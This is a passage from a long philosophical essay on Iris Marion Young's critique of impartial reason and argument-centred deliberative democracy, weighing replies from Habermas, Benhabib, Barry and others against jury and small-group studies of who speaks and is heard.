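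Young also noticed that philosophers tend to explain the impartial standpoint by imagining impossible situations. Nagel imagined someone whose senses no longer work and who receives words and pictures about the world through direct nerve stimulation. The legal theorist Bruce Ackerman imagined settlers who land on a planet where they can turn a substance called manna into anything they want. They bring no religions or group loyalties with them, and they have to discuss how to share the manna. But Ackerman had to add a Commander to referee their discussion, and Young pointed out that the Commander does this from an impartial standpoint.

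These arguments prove less than Young wanted. A judge may care that the right side wins without caring which side it is, so her need for a motive does not show that she has to favour anyone. And although everyone judges from some point of view, some people take more into account than others. The manager would be less partial if she had read the bus timetable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly replies that trying to put oneself in other people's place may be worthwhile even if one never fully succeeds, and that people can understand impartiality as openness to as many voices as possible, without supposing an unsituated point of view.

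Young agreed that moral reasoning requires some distance from one's impulses and interests. She doubted that anyone could reach the impartial result by sympathetic imagination, as Okin proposed, because she thought people in different social positions cannot fully share each other's perspectives. Her argument is strongest on the narrower point that the manager did not know the timetable mattered and would not have learned this by being more detached.

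### The political uses of impartiality

Defenders of the ideal could still say that people judge better when they aim at impartiality, however far they fall short. Young answered by examining how else people use the belief that someone can be impartial. She called an idea ideological if belief in it helps maintain domination or oppression, by justifying it or by hiding better ways of living together.

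One such belief is that the state is a neutral umpire, as John Locke described it, above private quarrels. G. W. F. Hegel wanted a separate class of civil servants, chosen by examination, to look after the general interest, with state salaries so that private business would not distract them. Young replied that officials have backgrounds and interests like everyone else, and that working in government gives them a partial view of society. Where some groups have far more money and information than others, giving them all the same formal chance to press their interests will usually favour the powerful. She also thought that belief in a neutral state narrows the discussion of justice. If citizens can trust the government to weigh everyone's interests, they may as well pursue their own, and they will argue about who gets what but not about who should have the power to decide.

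The belief that officials and managers can be impartial also supports their authority. In a society of equals, an official can't claim the right to rule others because he is a better kind of person, but he can claim that he has considered everybody's interests and reached the decision they would have reached themselves in a fair discussion. They then don't need to hold the discussion. They may give evidence at a hearing, but he decides. The word "could" in Habermas's principles also leaves room for an official to decide without holding the discussion.

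Young's most serious charge is that members of privileged groups mistake their own view for the neutral one. Someone who tries to abstract from her history keeps her assumptions but now takes them for facts about human nature. The manager of the care home believes that any competent adult can be at work by six if she sets an alarm. She is not being selfish, but Young thought that oppression does not require selfishness. When the assistants complain, they seem to her to be asking for special treatment, although the rule already suits people who own cars.

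Young also traced the history of this mistake. In the cities of eighteenth-century Europe, people of different classes, and to some extent of both sexes, mixed in coffee houses, salons and theatres, where they combined serious argument with jokes and satire. Jean-Jacques Rousseau and later republicans wanted a more unified public. They expected citizens to rise above desire and feeling to find the general will, while women looked after these at home. Drawing on the historian Ronald Takaki, Young wrote that Thomas Jefferson and other early American republicans associated Black and Indigenous people with wild nature and passion, and defended restricting citizenship to white men by arguing that the nation's unity required homogeneous citizens and dispassionate reason.

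Young inferred that the ideal of an impartial public itself leads to exclusion, and that these men had not simply failed to live up to it. The history does not settle whether she was right, because excluded people could also use a universal principle against the men who had proclaimed it. The women who met at Seneca Falls in 1848, for example, demanded their rights by adapting the wording of the American Declaration of Independence to include women. But the history does show that people can believe in an impartial public and see no contradiction in excluding most of the population from it.

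### What Young took from Habermas

Young rejected the ideal of impartiality, but she did not want officials and citizens to follow their self-interest. She thought moral theorists had offered a false choice between selfishness and a general standpoint, because people also get beyond selfishness when they meet others who insist on their own needs. Her alternative to impartial reason was therefore an ethics of communication, and she believed that no contemporary thinker had developed one further than Habermas. She accepted his view that moral reasoning is dialogical and requires conditions of equal power.

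Young also thought that Habermas did not keep to this. Following Benhabib's *Critique, Norm, and Utopia* (1986), she said he hesitated between the generalized and the concrete other. She saw his participants' initial commitment to agreement and the better argument as another artificial starting point, like those of Rawls and Ackerman. Habermas also separated discourse about feelings from discourse about norms, and took argument as his model of speech. His claim that participants implicitly seek consensus reminded her of the old republican wish for a united public.

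Habermas allowed only generalizable interests to support a norm, but the term can be read in two ways. If an interest counts only when everyone shares it, the assistants' interest in a later start is excluded, because the cooks do not share it. Young preferred a reading that Benhabib suggested, in which an interest is generalizable if others can recognize it without violation of their rights and without domination. Only the assistants who come by bus need to have the interest in that case, but they have to present it as a claim that others have reason to respect. The wording of U seems closer to this reading, since it refers to how a norm affects each person's interests and does not require those interests to be alike.

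### Impartial rules and partial people

The British political philosopher Brian Barry answered critics who thought impartiality would make people cold and detached. In *Justice as Impartiality* (1995), he distinguished first-order impartiality, which concerns everyday conduct, from second-order impartiality, which concerns the rules of a society. *A Theory of Impartial Justice* (Cross, 2001) describes his test for such rules. Barry imagined people looking for principles that others with the same aim could also accept, and he counted a rule as just if none of them could reasonably reject it. He took this test from the American philosopher T. M. Scanlon. He left out Rawls's veil of ignorance because he thought people who do not know their own circumstances cannot really agree to anything.

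Rules that pass the test leave plenty of room for partial conduct. Parents, for example, must be impartial between their own children but may put them before other people's children. People may also choose their friends on whatever basis they like. Nobody would accept rules that took this freedom away.

Barry's distinction answers part of Young's case. Impartial rules can protect love and loyalty, and they can require people to consider the situation. The manager's rule, for example, might have excused lateness caused by public transport. She applied her actual rule impartially, but it was not impartial in Barry's sense, because assistants who depend on the bus could reasonably reject it.

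Barry's test does not ensure that anyone asks the employees, because the agreement is hypothetical. Cross reports that Barry said his theory attributes a common standard of reasonableness to the parties. If the manager applies this standard on her own, she may conclude that no reasonable employee would object to getting up on time. Young's complaint about the solitary reasoner then applies to whoever decides which objections are reasonable.

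The feminist philosopher Diemut Bubeck objected that Barry lets principles of justice decide how much room there is for care. She thought each should be able to outweigh the other. But Cross notes that she conceded the need for impartiality in existing political regimes, the institutions Young most wanted to change. According to Times Higher Education's *Liberty, neutrality, equity*, Barry endorsed feminist criticism of injustice in the family and rejected any opposition between care and justice. In politics he came close to some of Young's demands. He wanted everyone to have meaningful access to the political process, and participants to accept reasonable objections no matter who made them.

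### Removing particular biases

The American philosopher Marilyn Friedman, whose article "The Impracticality of Impartiality" (1989) Young cited, made a more modest proposal. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she argued that someone who reached the impartial standpoint would have no independent way of confirming it. Friedman therefore advised people to look for specific biases and remove them, with help from others who notice what they miss. The manager, for example, can correct a rule that favours drivers without knowing what a completely impartial rule would be.

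*Equanimity and Intimacy* defends this practice of removing bias through dialogue, but draws on two Tibetan Buddhist thinkers to argue that it depends on a more basic practice of equanimity. This addition seems sensible, since a manager who listens only to the employees she likes will learn little about her own biases.

Friedman's proposal faces a difficulty that also affects Young. Calling something a bias implies that it distorts a judgment, which seems to require some idea of an undistorted one. The philosopher Louise Antony named this problem the bias paradox in 1993. *The bias paradox* describes it as a conflict between two commitments of feminist philosophers, who reject impartial objectivity but also want to assert that women's oppression is real. Without impartiality, at least as an ideal, they seem to have no principled way to judge between beliefs. If every standpoint is partial,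 the manager can tell the assistants that she has her view of lateness and they have theirs.

Young's answer to this was that she was not giving up the equal moral worth of all persons. She distinguished two kinds of universality, including everyone in moral and social life and adopting a general point of view, and held that people can have the first without the second. She can therefore object that the manager made a rule for people who had no say in it. But this objection appeals to a standard that holds for everybody, which in Barry's terms is second-order impartiality. Young's claim to have abandoned the ideal altogether is therefore hard to maintain, though she can still hold that no one is impartial enough to do without hearing from other people.

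Garrett (2014), in *Recovering an Ideal*, suggested keeping the word "impartiality" for the kind of listening that Young wanted. He argued that her criticism applies only if one confuses impartiality with detached objectivity. On his definition, people become more impartial as they listen to others and take in their perspectives, rather than just imagining them. This removes much of the disagreement, but a manager could listen carefully to everyone, and so be very impartial in Garrett's sense, yet still make the decision alone.

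### A public of people who differ

Young wanted the people affected by a decision to make it. She argued that if nobody can claim to decide impartially on behalf of others, undemocratic decisions about collective action have no moral justification left. She held that a just procedure must give a voice and a vote to all the particular groups that a decision involves and affects. This would happen in what she called a heterogeneous public, where people appear with their differences and respect those of others, even without fully understanding them.

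Young defined "public" as what is open and accessible. People do not have to leave their sex, religion or occupation behind when they enter it. She stated two principles for such a public:

- Nobody may force a person, an action or an aspect of someone's life into privacy.
- Nobody may rule out a social institution or practice in advance as a subject for public discussion.

Her main example for the first principle was that many Americans around 1990 thought gay people had a right to their sexuality as long as they kept it out of sight. For the second, she mentioned domestic violence and the division of housework, which the women's movement had made into public questions, and business investment, which companies still treated as their own affair. Individuals keep the right to withhold parts of their lives from others, so Daniel could choose whether to tell anyone about his childhood.

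Young criticized interest-group politics because each party pursues its own gain, often in private negotiations, and has no duty to answer the claims of others. In "Social Difference as a Political Resource," a chapter of her later book *Inclusion and Democracy* (2000), she disputed the assumption that citizens must either compete in self-regarding groups or set their particular affiliations aside and seek a common good. She thought people could keep their affiliations and still be fair, because in a shared discussion they have to listen to people in other positions and justify their own claims to them.

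In the care home, the day assistants might explain at a staff meeting that the first bus arrives at ten past six. The night assistants might answer that they cannot leave until somebody relieves them, and that one of them has to be home before her husband goes to work. The day assistants then need a proposal that the night assistants can accept, so they might suggest changing shifts at a quarter past six and paying for a taxi on mornings when the bus is late. Each assistant can find this fair without forgetting which shift she works, and the manager could hardly have arrived at it without taking the shifts into account.

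Young thought that people in such discussions have a reason to listen, because others will not listen to a selfish person who refuses to hear them. This works less well on a manager who can dismiss her staff than among people who need one another's cooperation, so Young wanted to dismantle hierarchies of decision-making. A majority may not need to listen either. If there are twenty day assistants and four night assistants, the twenty can hear the four out and then outvote them. Young's condition that a valid claim must not violate other people's rights or subject them to domination would protect the four. But by appealing to it, they would be asking the majority for a decision that is acceptable from both shifts' positions, which is close to what Habermas demanded in U.

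## Young's case against deliberation centred on argument

At the care home's staff meeting, the day assistants might outvote the night assistants without having heard them. Suppose one of the night assistants speaks slowly, in her second language. She begins by describing a morning when nobody relieved her until half past six. Her husband had already left for work, and her children were alone in the flat. Two colleagues look at their phones while she talks. The chair thanks her and asks whether anyone has a proposal. Although she had her turn, the discussion goes on as if she had said nothing.

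Young addressed this problem in "Communication and the Other" (1996) and in the second chapter of *Inclusion and Democracy*. She criticized deliberative democracy, a view that owes much to Habermas and holds that political decisions are legitimate if free and equal citizens have reasoned about them in public. In the essay, translated into Spanish as *La democracia y “el otro”* (2015), she preferred deliberative democracy to interest-group politics. But she thought deliberative theorists had reduced public reasoning to argument and had one particular way of arguing in mind.

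### Present but not heard

Young distinguished two ways of excluding people from a decision. External exclusion keeps them out of the discussion. Public meetings, for example, often attract fewer women than men and fewer workers than professionals, and seldom include disabled people. Internal exclusion affects people who do take part, when others patronize them or ignore or dismiss what they say. Simone Chambers (2007), in *Public Reason that Speaks to People*, wrote that deliberative theorists had always opposed external exclusion but had overlooked internal exclusion until Young pointed it out.

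Internal exclusion is hard to prove because it can occur even when everyone follows the rules. Habermas required that everyone have an equal opportunity to contribute, and the chair can truthfully say that the night assistant had one. The remedies for external exclusion, such as scheduling the meeting when the night shift can attend, have already worked in her case.

Deliberative theorists recognized that inequality can spoil a discussion, and they required participants to set political and economic power aside. Young thought this was not enough, because people also bring to a meeting a sense of how far they are entitled to speak, and they rank one another's ways of speaking. Even if the manager promised that nobody would lose her job over anything she said, the night assistant might still expect her colleagues to find her tedious, and they might in fact do so.

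### The rules of good argument

According to Young, theorists modelled deliberation on scientific debates, parliaments and courts. Upper- and middle-class men had run these institutions for most of their history, and she thought the men's manners had come to define what people mean by reason. She identified several norms that seem neutral but favour speakers who grew up with them.

Debate in parliaments and courts is a contest that favours people who assert things over people who explore an idea or try to conciliate. Young cited research on public meetings in which women tended to give information and ask questions, while men tended to state opinions and start disputes. She also suspected that people often agree to the better argument only because they can't think of a reply. She quoted Habermas's description of participants as competing with arguments. He had added that they compete to convince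 one another, which makes the contest a means to agreement, but participants who can't think quickly still lose it.

Listeners also respect speech that moves from premises to a conclusion and presents the particular case as an instance of a principle. The night assistant began with her children and never stated a principle. Young noticed that many people in classrooms, courts and council chambers apologize for speaking hesitantly or wandering from the point.

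Finally, people tend to mistake calm for objectivity. Speakers who get angry, come close to tears, gesture a great deal or exaggerate for effect discredit their own reasons. Young thought this norm of calm suits white middle-class men, whose way of speaking is more controlled, and disadvantages women and members of racial minorities, who tend to value the open expression of feeling.

Put this way, the claim comes close to a stereotype. Karpowitz, Mendelberg and Shaker (2012) point out in *Gender Inequality in Deliberative Participation* that average differences between individual men and women are often small and inconsistent compared with the variation within each sex, although group dynamics can make them large. Young needs only the weaker claim that in every society only some people have learned the approved manner, at home or at university, and that listeners take it for a sign of good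 judgment.

Deveaux (2016) describes a related difficulty for cultural and religious minorities. Some Indigenous peoples, among others, object to having to "translate" their claims into reasons that anyone could accept, and feel alienated by the demand. Principle U imposes such a demand. Groups that already speak in ways similar to the institution's do not need to translate their claims, and may not notice that others do.

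### Unity as a premise and as a goal

Young's other criticism in the 1996 essay concerned the expectation of unity. Some theorists treat unity as the starting point for deliberation. The political philosopher Michael Walzer, for instance, held that effective social criticism appeals to understandings that a community already shares. Young replied that a society of many cultures may not share enough to settle its serious conflicts. She also argued that if people only have to remember what they have in common, they see themselves reflected in one another and nobody has to revise her opinion.

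Others make unity the goal and ask participants to put their particular interests aside for the common good. Young thought that where groups have unequal influence, the more influential ones will usually define that good. The chair of the staff meeting might ask everyone to think of the residents first. Hardly anyone would object, but if she takes this to mean that the night shift must stay until relief arrives, the night assistants will seem selfish when they mention their children.

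A democratic public needs some unity, and Young named three conditions for it. Its members must live close together and affect one another's lives, grant each other formally equal respect, and accept common procedures for discussing and deciding. Under these conditions she saw differences as a resource, because participants who meet people with other experiences learn that their own views are partial and see how a proposal would affect people whose lives they do not know.

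For Young, the day assistants understand the night shift better when they learn something about it that they did not know and could not have worked out from their own lives. This differs from the everyday sense of reaching an understanding, which often means coming to think alike.

### Greeting

Young proposed adding greeting, rhetoric and narrative to argument, an ideal she called communicative democracy. She still regarded argument as necessary to public discussion.

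Young used "greeting" to mean everything people say to acknowledge one another without asserting anything, such as "good morning" or "how are you?", and also compliments, polite deference, handshakes and shared meals. She took the idea from the French philosopher Emmanuel Levinas, who distinguished what somebody says from the act of addressing another person. Her example is a negotiation between parties with different cultures and aims. They cannot begin with the disputed issue because they do not trust each other yet, so they first address one another by honorific titles and praise one another's achievements. Later, when they are angry, further courtesies keep them negotiating.

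Argument cannot provide this acknowledgement, because an argument may be sound without being addressed to anybody. Chambers says that when she first read *Inclusion and Democracy*, she was puzzled to find a whole section on greeting in a book about politics. She came to agree with Young that besides offering reasons others can accept, participants "must also explicitly acknowledge the others whom they aim to persuade". The day assistants might have excellent reasons for a later start but present them only to the manager, without addressing the night assistants as people they should also persuade.

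Plato condemned flattery, and Young described greeting as its virtuous form. In practice, the two can be difficult to tell apart. A manager can learn the names of all the night assistants and praise their dedication each week without changing the rota. If the praise makes them reluctant to complain, it has weakened their position.

### Rhetoric

Young uses "rhetoric" for the ways a speaker adapts what she says to a particular audience and occasion, including tone, humour, images and figures of speech. Enlightenment writers distrusted rhetoric, and Kant called it an art of deceiving people with beautiful illusion. Some deliberative theorists shared this distrust. One of them, Thomas Spragens, cited Hitler's contempt for the irrational masses as a warning against speakers who inflame passions.

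Young replied with the example of Plato's *Gorgias*, in which Socrates attacks the rhetoricians for pleasing their audiences instead of telling the truth. Yet he flatters the other speakers to keep them talking, uses irony, ridicule and false modesty, and ends by telling a myth. Young concluded that nobody can separate argument from rhetoric as Socrates wished, and that the useful distinction is between good and bad rhetoric.

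Rhetoric holds people's attention, and even a sound argument convinces nobody if it bores them. Chambers finds two further arguments in Young. One is that a dispassionate tone can itself be a rhetorical device, which people use to present their own interests as neutral. The other is that when institutions try to keep rhetoric out, they mostly silence groups that already have little power. But Chambers thinks Young's positive argument for rhetoric has influenced deliberative theory most. A speaker who chooses her words for a particular audience has to consider what its members need and care about, so she engages with them instead of lecturing them.

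A demagogue uses the same skill, since he also studies what his audience cares about. The example of Socrates shows that argument always comes with some rhetoric, but listeners cannot learn from it how to recognize bad rhetoric.

### Narrative

Young gave most weight to narrative. In her hypothetical example, students who use wheelchairs ask their university for money to remove the obstacles to their studies. They make their case largely by telling stories about the physical, social and emotional difficulties they meet. Young argued that these stories give other students enough understanding of the situation to see that they do not share the experience, but do not enable them to adopt the standpoint of someone in a wheelchair.

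Stories can also explain values. An argument persuades only people who accept its premises, and the two sides in a conflict between cultures may not share them. Young's example was the Lakota, who hold the Black Hills of South Dakota sacred and claim a special moral right to stop forestry there. Other South Dakotans cannot deduce the importance of the hills from their own beliefs, but they can begin to understand it through myths in which the hills are leading characters and stories of what individual Lakota and their families have experienced there.

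Finally, people who tell their own story also describe the other people in it. The night assistant's account of her morning includes the day assistants, who arrive late, chat in the corridor and don't know anyone is waiting for them. The day assistants could learn from her account how they appear to her. Young thought a public that combined such accounts from every position in society would know more than the people in any one position.

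In *Inclusion and Democracy*, Young added the case of people who suffer a wrong for which their society has no word. Before the 1970s, women whose bosses pestered them for sex had no general term for what was happening to them. They told one another their stories and found that they were alike. Only then could anyone define sexual harassment and argue that the law should forbid it. A debate that admitted only well-formed arguments would have excluded these women until then.

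Even a partly true story can mislead if the case is unusual. In his 1976 campaign for the Republican presidential nomination, Ronald Reagan told audiences about a woman in Chicago who collected welfare payments under dozens of names. She existed and had committed fraud, but she was such an extraordinary criminal that voters could learn almost nothing from her case about the millions of families who received welfare.

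Young replied to such dangers at the end of her chapter. She said that people can also deceive with arguments, for instance by choosing their statistics, and that the cure for misleading speech is more speech that exposes it. That would often mean answering a story with an argument, for example to show that Reagan's example was untypical, which is a good reason for Young to have kept argument. She also held that a story can be a step in an argument, since people often have to describe their lives to show that they need something.

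### Was Young fair to deliberative theory?

One objection is that Young attacked a theory nobody held. Habermas let participants speak of their needs, and neither D nor U prescribes a tone of voice. If the night assistant weeps while she explains that her children were alone, she has still given a reason, and participants who ignore it have violated Habermas's rules. Deliberative theorists also did not expect unanimity in practice. Rawls, for example, allowed citizens to settle even fundamental questions by a vote, provided they voted on their sincere view of what shared political values require.

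Amy Gutmann and Dennis Thompson, two American deliberative theorists, defended impassioned speech in *Democracy and Disagreement*, which appeared in the same year as Young's essay. They discussed a speech by Carol Moseley Braun, then the only Black member of the United States Senate. In July 1993 the Senate voted 52 to 48 to keep alive a measure renewing the patent on an emblem that contained a Confederate flag. Moseley Braun then spoke against it at length and with open anger, as a descendant of slaves. Her speech led most senators to see the measure as a question about slavery for the first time, and in a second vote the Senate rejected it 75 to 25.

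The objection is right about the theories' principles. It is weaker against Young's point about practice, because even when a theory permits tears, listeners may still think less of the person who cries. Chambers, who had defended Habermas's approach in an earlier book, accepted this criticism of practice. She thought the mistake was to believe that one can recognize good reasons by the style in which they are presented. A deliberative theorist can drop that belief and still require good reasons.

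### The language of laws

Benhabib edited *Democracy and Difference* (1996), in which Young's essay first appeared, and answered it in her own contribution, "Toward a Deliberative Model of Democratic Legitimacy". She argued that greeting, rhetoric and storytelling belong to informal communication and cannot become the public language of legislatures and other institutions under the rule of law. To be legitimate, she held, such institutions must state the grounds of their decisions in terms that everyone can examine. A law is general and applies for stated reasons to everyone in a specified group. Benhabib thought that institutions relying on Young's forms of speech would become arbitrary, because nobody can say how far the effect of a greeting extends and some people will not understand another's story. Rhetoric can move people to act without reasons, so she expected it to limit justice more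 often than promote it.

This is an uncharitable account of what Young proposed. She was describing how people should talk before they decide, and she did not suggest writing statutes as anecdotes. But Benhabib identified a real difficulty with making the decision itself. Suppose the night assistant's story persuades the meeting to let her leave at six. Another night assistant, whose mother has dementia, then asks whether she may leave too. Unless the home has a rule, such as letting staff leave on time when someone at home cannot safely be alone, its answer will depend on who tells the more touching story.

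Somebody therefore has to turn the story into a general claim. Benhabib's requirement does not specify who should do this, and much of the injustice that Deveaux describes comes from leaving it to the person who finds it hardest. The chair could ask the night assistant what she needs and then propose the wording. Wu (2022), in *論審議的多元溝通模式*, similarly divides the work by treating democracy as a system of connected settings, where rhetoric and narrative that satisfy certain minimum norms can serve different functions at different stages of deliberation. Stories may be most useful when people are working out what the problem is, while a court announcing its verdict owes the parties general reasons.

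The Australian political theorist John Dryzek suggested norms for deciding which speech to admit. In *Deliberative Democracy and Beyond* (2000) he accepted all of Young's forms on two conditions, which he applied to argument as well:

- The communication must not involve coercion or the threat of it.
- It must connect the particular to the general.

Coercion here includes open threats, but also a group pressing its members to tell only the approved version of their experience, or a speaker manipulating people's emotions. The second condition excludes stories that concern only the teller. The wheelchair users' stories meet it because their difficulties show what a university owes to any student whom its buildings keep out.

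Dryzek's conditions are sensible, but they can admit misleading stories and exclude important ones. Reagan's story connected a particular woman to a general claim about welfare, but the claim did not follow from her case, so listeners also need to ask how typical a story is. A woman who described her boss's behaviour in 1965 might not have been able to say what general problem it was an example of. If participants apply the second condition at once, they will dismiss the stories Young most wanted them to hear. They can avoid this by looking for the connection together after hearing the story, instead of making it a condition for telling the story.

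### Who speaks in real discussions

Researchers have tested some of the factual claims in Young's account of internal exclusion. The American political scientist Lynn Sanders, in "Against Deliberation" (1997), relied mainly on jury studies. Juries are a good test because their members are formally equal and must reason with one another until they decide. According to The Jury Expert's *Expressing Anger Increases Male Jurors Influence but Decreases Female Jurors Influence* (2016), research since the 1950s has found that jurors of higher social status take a larger part in deliberation. In mock juries, women spoke less than men and were more likely to change their vote. Sanders also cited evidence that men more often became jury leaders.

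These findings support Young's claim that formally equal participants may have unequal influence, but they do not show that the style of argument causes the inequality. Sanders went further than Young and doubted that democrats should promote deliberation at all while such inequalities last. She recommended testimony, in which people tell their own story without having to seek common ground.

The Jury Expert also describes an experiment that bears on the norm of calm. After reading about a murder case, 210 participants exchanged messages with what they thought were five other jurors, but the experimenters had written those jurors' messages in advance. Four of the supposed jurors agreed with the participant and one held out. The holdout had either a man's or a woman's name and wrote in an unemotional, angry or fearful tone. Participants became less sure of their own verdict when an angry holdout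 had a man's name, but surer of it when the same angry words came from a woman.

This result confirms that expressing anger can discredit a speaker, but only if the speaker is a woman. It also suggests that Young's explanation is incomplete. The man and the woman wrote identical messages, so differences in how they learned to speak cannot explain why only the woman was discredited. A meeting that welcomed passionate speech might therefore mainly benefit men who speak that way.

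The most detailed evidence on speaking time comes from Karpowitz and colleagues. They randomly assigned 470 people to 94 groups of five, with between zero and five women in each. Each group had to choose the most just principle for redistributing money that its members would later earn by correcting spelling errors. A throw of dice determined whether a group had to decide unanimously or by majority, in a secret ballot. The discussions lasted 25 minutes on average, and the researchers recorded each person on a separate track. An equal share of the speaking time would have been 20 per cent per person.

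| Women in the group | Majority rule: average woman | Majority rule: average man | Unanimity: average woman | Unanimity: average man |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.0% | 21.8% | 17.9% | 20.5% |
| 2 | 16.6% | 22.2% | 17.6% | 21.6% |
| 3 | 16.3% | 25.5% | 17.3% | 24.0% |
| 4 | 20.4% | 18.3% | 17.8% | 28.9% |

In five of the eight kinds of mixed group, men spoke significantly more than women, and in none did women speak significantly more than men. Under majority rule, a woman alone among four men spoke about three fifths as much as each of them, but the gap disappeared when four of the five members were women. When the group had to be unanimous, a lone woman spoke for close to an equal share of the time, while a lone man among four women spoke for nearly 29 per cent of it. The researchers suggest that unanimity encourages whichever gender is in the minority because it makes every vote count.

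After the discussion, members privately named the most influential person in their group, and those who had talked more received more votes. The gap between women and men remained when the researchers controlled for differences of opinion about redistribution and for whether others had already expressed the women's views, so neither explains it.

These results strongly support the existence of internal exclusion, but they count against the idea that reasoned argument silences women wherever it takes place. All the groups had the same task and the same instruction to hold a full and open discussion, yet whether the inequality appeared depended on the voting rule and the number of women. The results also complicate Young's suspicion of consensus, because outnumbered women did better when the group needed everyone's agreement, as U requires, than when a majority could ignore them. The experiment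 was limited to six to ten groups of each kind and to white, non-Hispanic participants.

Because speaking time does not show whether anyone listens, Mendelberg, Karpowitz and Oliphant, in *Gender Inequality in Deliberation*, examined how group members interrupted one another. When women were few and the group decided by majority rule, the interruptions they received were more often hostile than supportive, and both they and others then saw them as less influential. When there were many women, or the decision had to be unanimous, supportive interruptions outnumbered hostile ones. Interruptions are closer than speaking time to what Young meant by internal exclusion, and the findings support her remark that people who are disregarded may lose confidence in themselves.

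### Whose stories people believe

Young thought that narrative would make discussion more equal, because everyone has a story and can tell it with the same authority. Francesca Polletta and John Lee examined this idea in "Is Telling Stories Good for Democracy?" (2006). They studied twelve online groups in which New Yorkers discussed, in 2002, how to rebuild the area around the destroyed World Trade Center. They analysed about 1,400 claims by some 260 participants, comparing claims supported with stories to claims supported with other reasons.

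Stories helped in several of the ways Young had predicted. Participants used them to introduce unfamiliar views and to show that they appreciated preferences they did not share. Because a story can be interpreted in more than one way, people who disagreed could sometimes find in it a compromise that neither had proposed. But participants considered stories less suitable for technical policy questions and told fewer of them when they thought they were discussing one. The study therefore supports Young's claim that narrative can help people understand those who differ from them, but not her hope that it escapes the ranking of some styles of speech above others.

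In *Storytelling in Politics*, published in Contexts, Polletta argued that cultural norms make some people's stories more believable than others'. If so, first-hand experience does not by itself give every storyteller equal authority. The night assistant knows better than anyone what happened that morning, but colleagues who already think of her as a complainer may hear her account as another excuse. They may also regard the rota as a technical matter and wait politely for her to finish before returning to it.

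## The defence of the general standpoint

Defenders of the general standpoint begin with the thought that the night assistant has a complaint against her colleagues only if they owe her the same attention they give one another. In their view, equal respect already requires what Benhabib and Young asked for, which is taking account of this particular woman, with her shift, her husband's working hours and her children. They think the two critics either misread Habermas and Rawls or blamed general principles for the careless way people apply them.

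### Equal treatment of people who differ

U requires equal consideration of each person's interests, because it refers to the consequences of a norm for each individual. A care home that serves every resident the same supper treats them all alike, but it does not give them equal consideration if one of them is diabetic, since her interest in a rule about supper differs from her neighbour's. Habermas wrote that people are equal to one another as persons and "at the same time absolutely different from all others" as individuals. He argued that a universalist morality must not attend to their equality at the expense of their individuality. He called for a "nonleveling and nonappropriating inclusion of the other in his otherness", which means including another person without making her resemble oneself or presuming to speak for her.

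Habermas also denied that people have to set aside their personal lives when they enter a discourse. Gaon (1998), in *Pluralizing Universal "Man"*, quotes his remark that practical discourse would lose all its content if participants did not bring their life histories, needs, traditions and memberships. His idealized conditions regulate the conversation, for example by ruling out threats, but leave the participants' identities as they are, whereas Rawls's veil of ignorance takes away what the parties know about themselves.

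Gaon thought that Habermas made two conflicting demands on participants. He wanted them to distance themselves for a time from the norms they grew up with, because otherwise their agreement would only reflect one way of life. He also wanted their different self-understandings to have "full play". Gaon argued that if these self-understandings have full play, the participants are partial, and nothing guarantees that their agreement is impartial. If the participants step back far enough to be impartial, they turn into Kant's reasoner without a history, and Benhabib's criticism of Rawls applies to Habermas as well. Gaon also denied that Habermas could treat impartial agreement as a mere ideal. She followed the German philosopher Albrecht Wellmer, who had pointed out that people can tell whether they have considered everyone's interests impartially only once they have actually agreed.

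This dilemma arises only if having a particular identity makes a person partial, which is not generally true. A nurse on a jury can use what she knows about bruises and still judge the defendant by the standard she would apply to anyone. She has to step back from the commitments in dispute, but she can still draw on the rest of her life.

The dilemma has more force when people disagree about what counts as a reason. Suppose a woman believes that God commands children to nurse their parents themselves. The other participants can take her belief into account as part of her value-orientations, and they should not accept a norm that forces her to act against it. But they need not accept God's command as a reason for everybody. In Habermas's terms, her reason must lose its "agent-relative meaning", the force it has only for those who share her outlook. She may feel that the others have considered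 her faith without taking it seriously as a claim to truth. Habermas could reply that they would treat an atheist's outlook the same way. This equal treatment is fair, but it supports Gaon's suspicion that participants must become somewhat more abstract than they are in ordinary life.

### Justice and solidarity

Habermas's most ambitious attempt to find room for care was "Justice and Solidarity", a 1984 essay on the sixth stage of Kohlberg's scale. Kohlberg had answered Gilligan by arguing that this stage already includes benevolence, or concern for other people's welfare, along with justice. Habermas agreed that equal treatment needs a complement but thought it should be solidarity rather than benevolence. Pierce (2015), in *Justice Without Solidarity?*, quotes him: "Justice conceived deontologically requires solidarity as its reverse side." Justice conceived deontologically is a matter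 of binding duties, separate from any account of the good life.

Solidarity in Habermas's sense is mutual, whereas benevolence can run in one direction, from those who have plenty to those who have little. People become individuals by growing up among others who talk to them, expect things of them and recognize them, and they still depend on such relationships as adults. Everyone who shares a way of life therefore has an interest in keeping its relationships intact. Habermas concluded that morality has to protect both the equal dignity of each individual and the relationships of mutual recognition in which individuals develop.

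Suppose a government clears a village for a reservoir. It gives every household a better house and the same compensation, but scatters the households over a dozen towns. Although the government has treated the villagers equally, they have lost the neighbours who minded their children and sat with them when they were ill. Solidarity, as Habermas described it, would give the villagers a moral claim to be resettled together, and explaining that claim would not require a separate ethic of care.

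Habermas's appeal to solidarity is a smaller concession to Benhabib than it appears. She had listed solidarity among the feelings that belong to the standpoint of the concrete other, but he means solidarity with people as fellow members of a community. It gives villagers a reason to look in on a sick old man, but they have to know him to realize that he dislikes having visitors before he has shaved. Benhabib can therefore answer that Habermas has extended what general norms protect without requiring anyone to understand a particular person.

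Habermas later gave up the claim that solidarity is the reverse side of justice. In a 2013 address to the World Congress of Philosophy in Athens, he said that this claim made solidarity a moral concept and took the politics out of it. He was discussing whether members of the European Union should make sacrifices for one another during the debt crisis, and he now thought that solidarity is always political and depends on people trusting that others will someday do the same for them. Pierce thinks Habermas should have kept his earlier view. He doubts that anyone can separate political communities from the supposedly pre-political ones in which people grow up, and he cites feminism and Black liberation as movements in which solidarity grew out of shared experience and became a political force.

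Pierce's examples are good, but they do not restore the whole original argument. People often develop solidarity in a struggle for justice, but this does not show that justice requires it of everybody. Without that step, a defender of Habermas has to rely on equal respect and actual discourse to take account of particular people.

### Habermas's answer to Gilligan

In *Moral Consciousness and Communicative Action* (1983), Habermas argued that Gilligan had conflated questions that a moral theory should keep separate. He distinguished whether a norm is valid from how to apply it to a particular case, and what everyone owes to everyone else from how I want to live or what kind of friend I want to be. He also separated knowing what is right from being moved to do it. Mature people have to deal with all these matters, but on his account Kohlberg's scale measured only their ability to justify norms.

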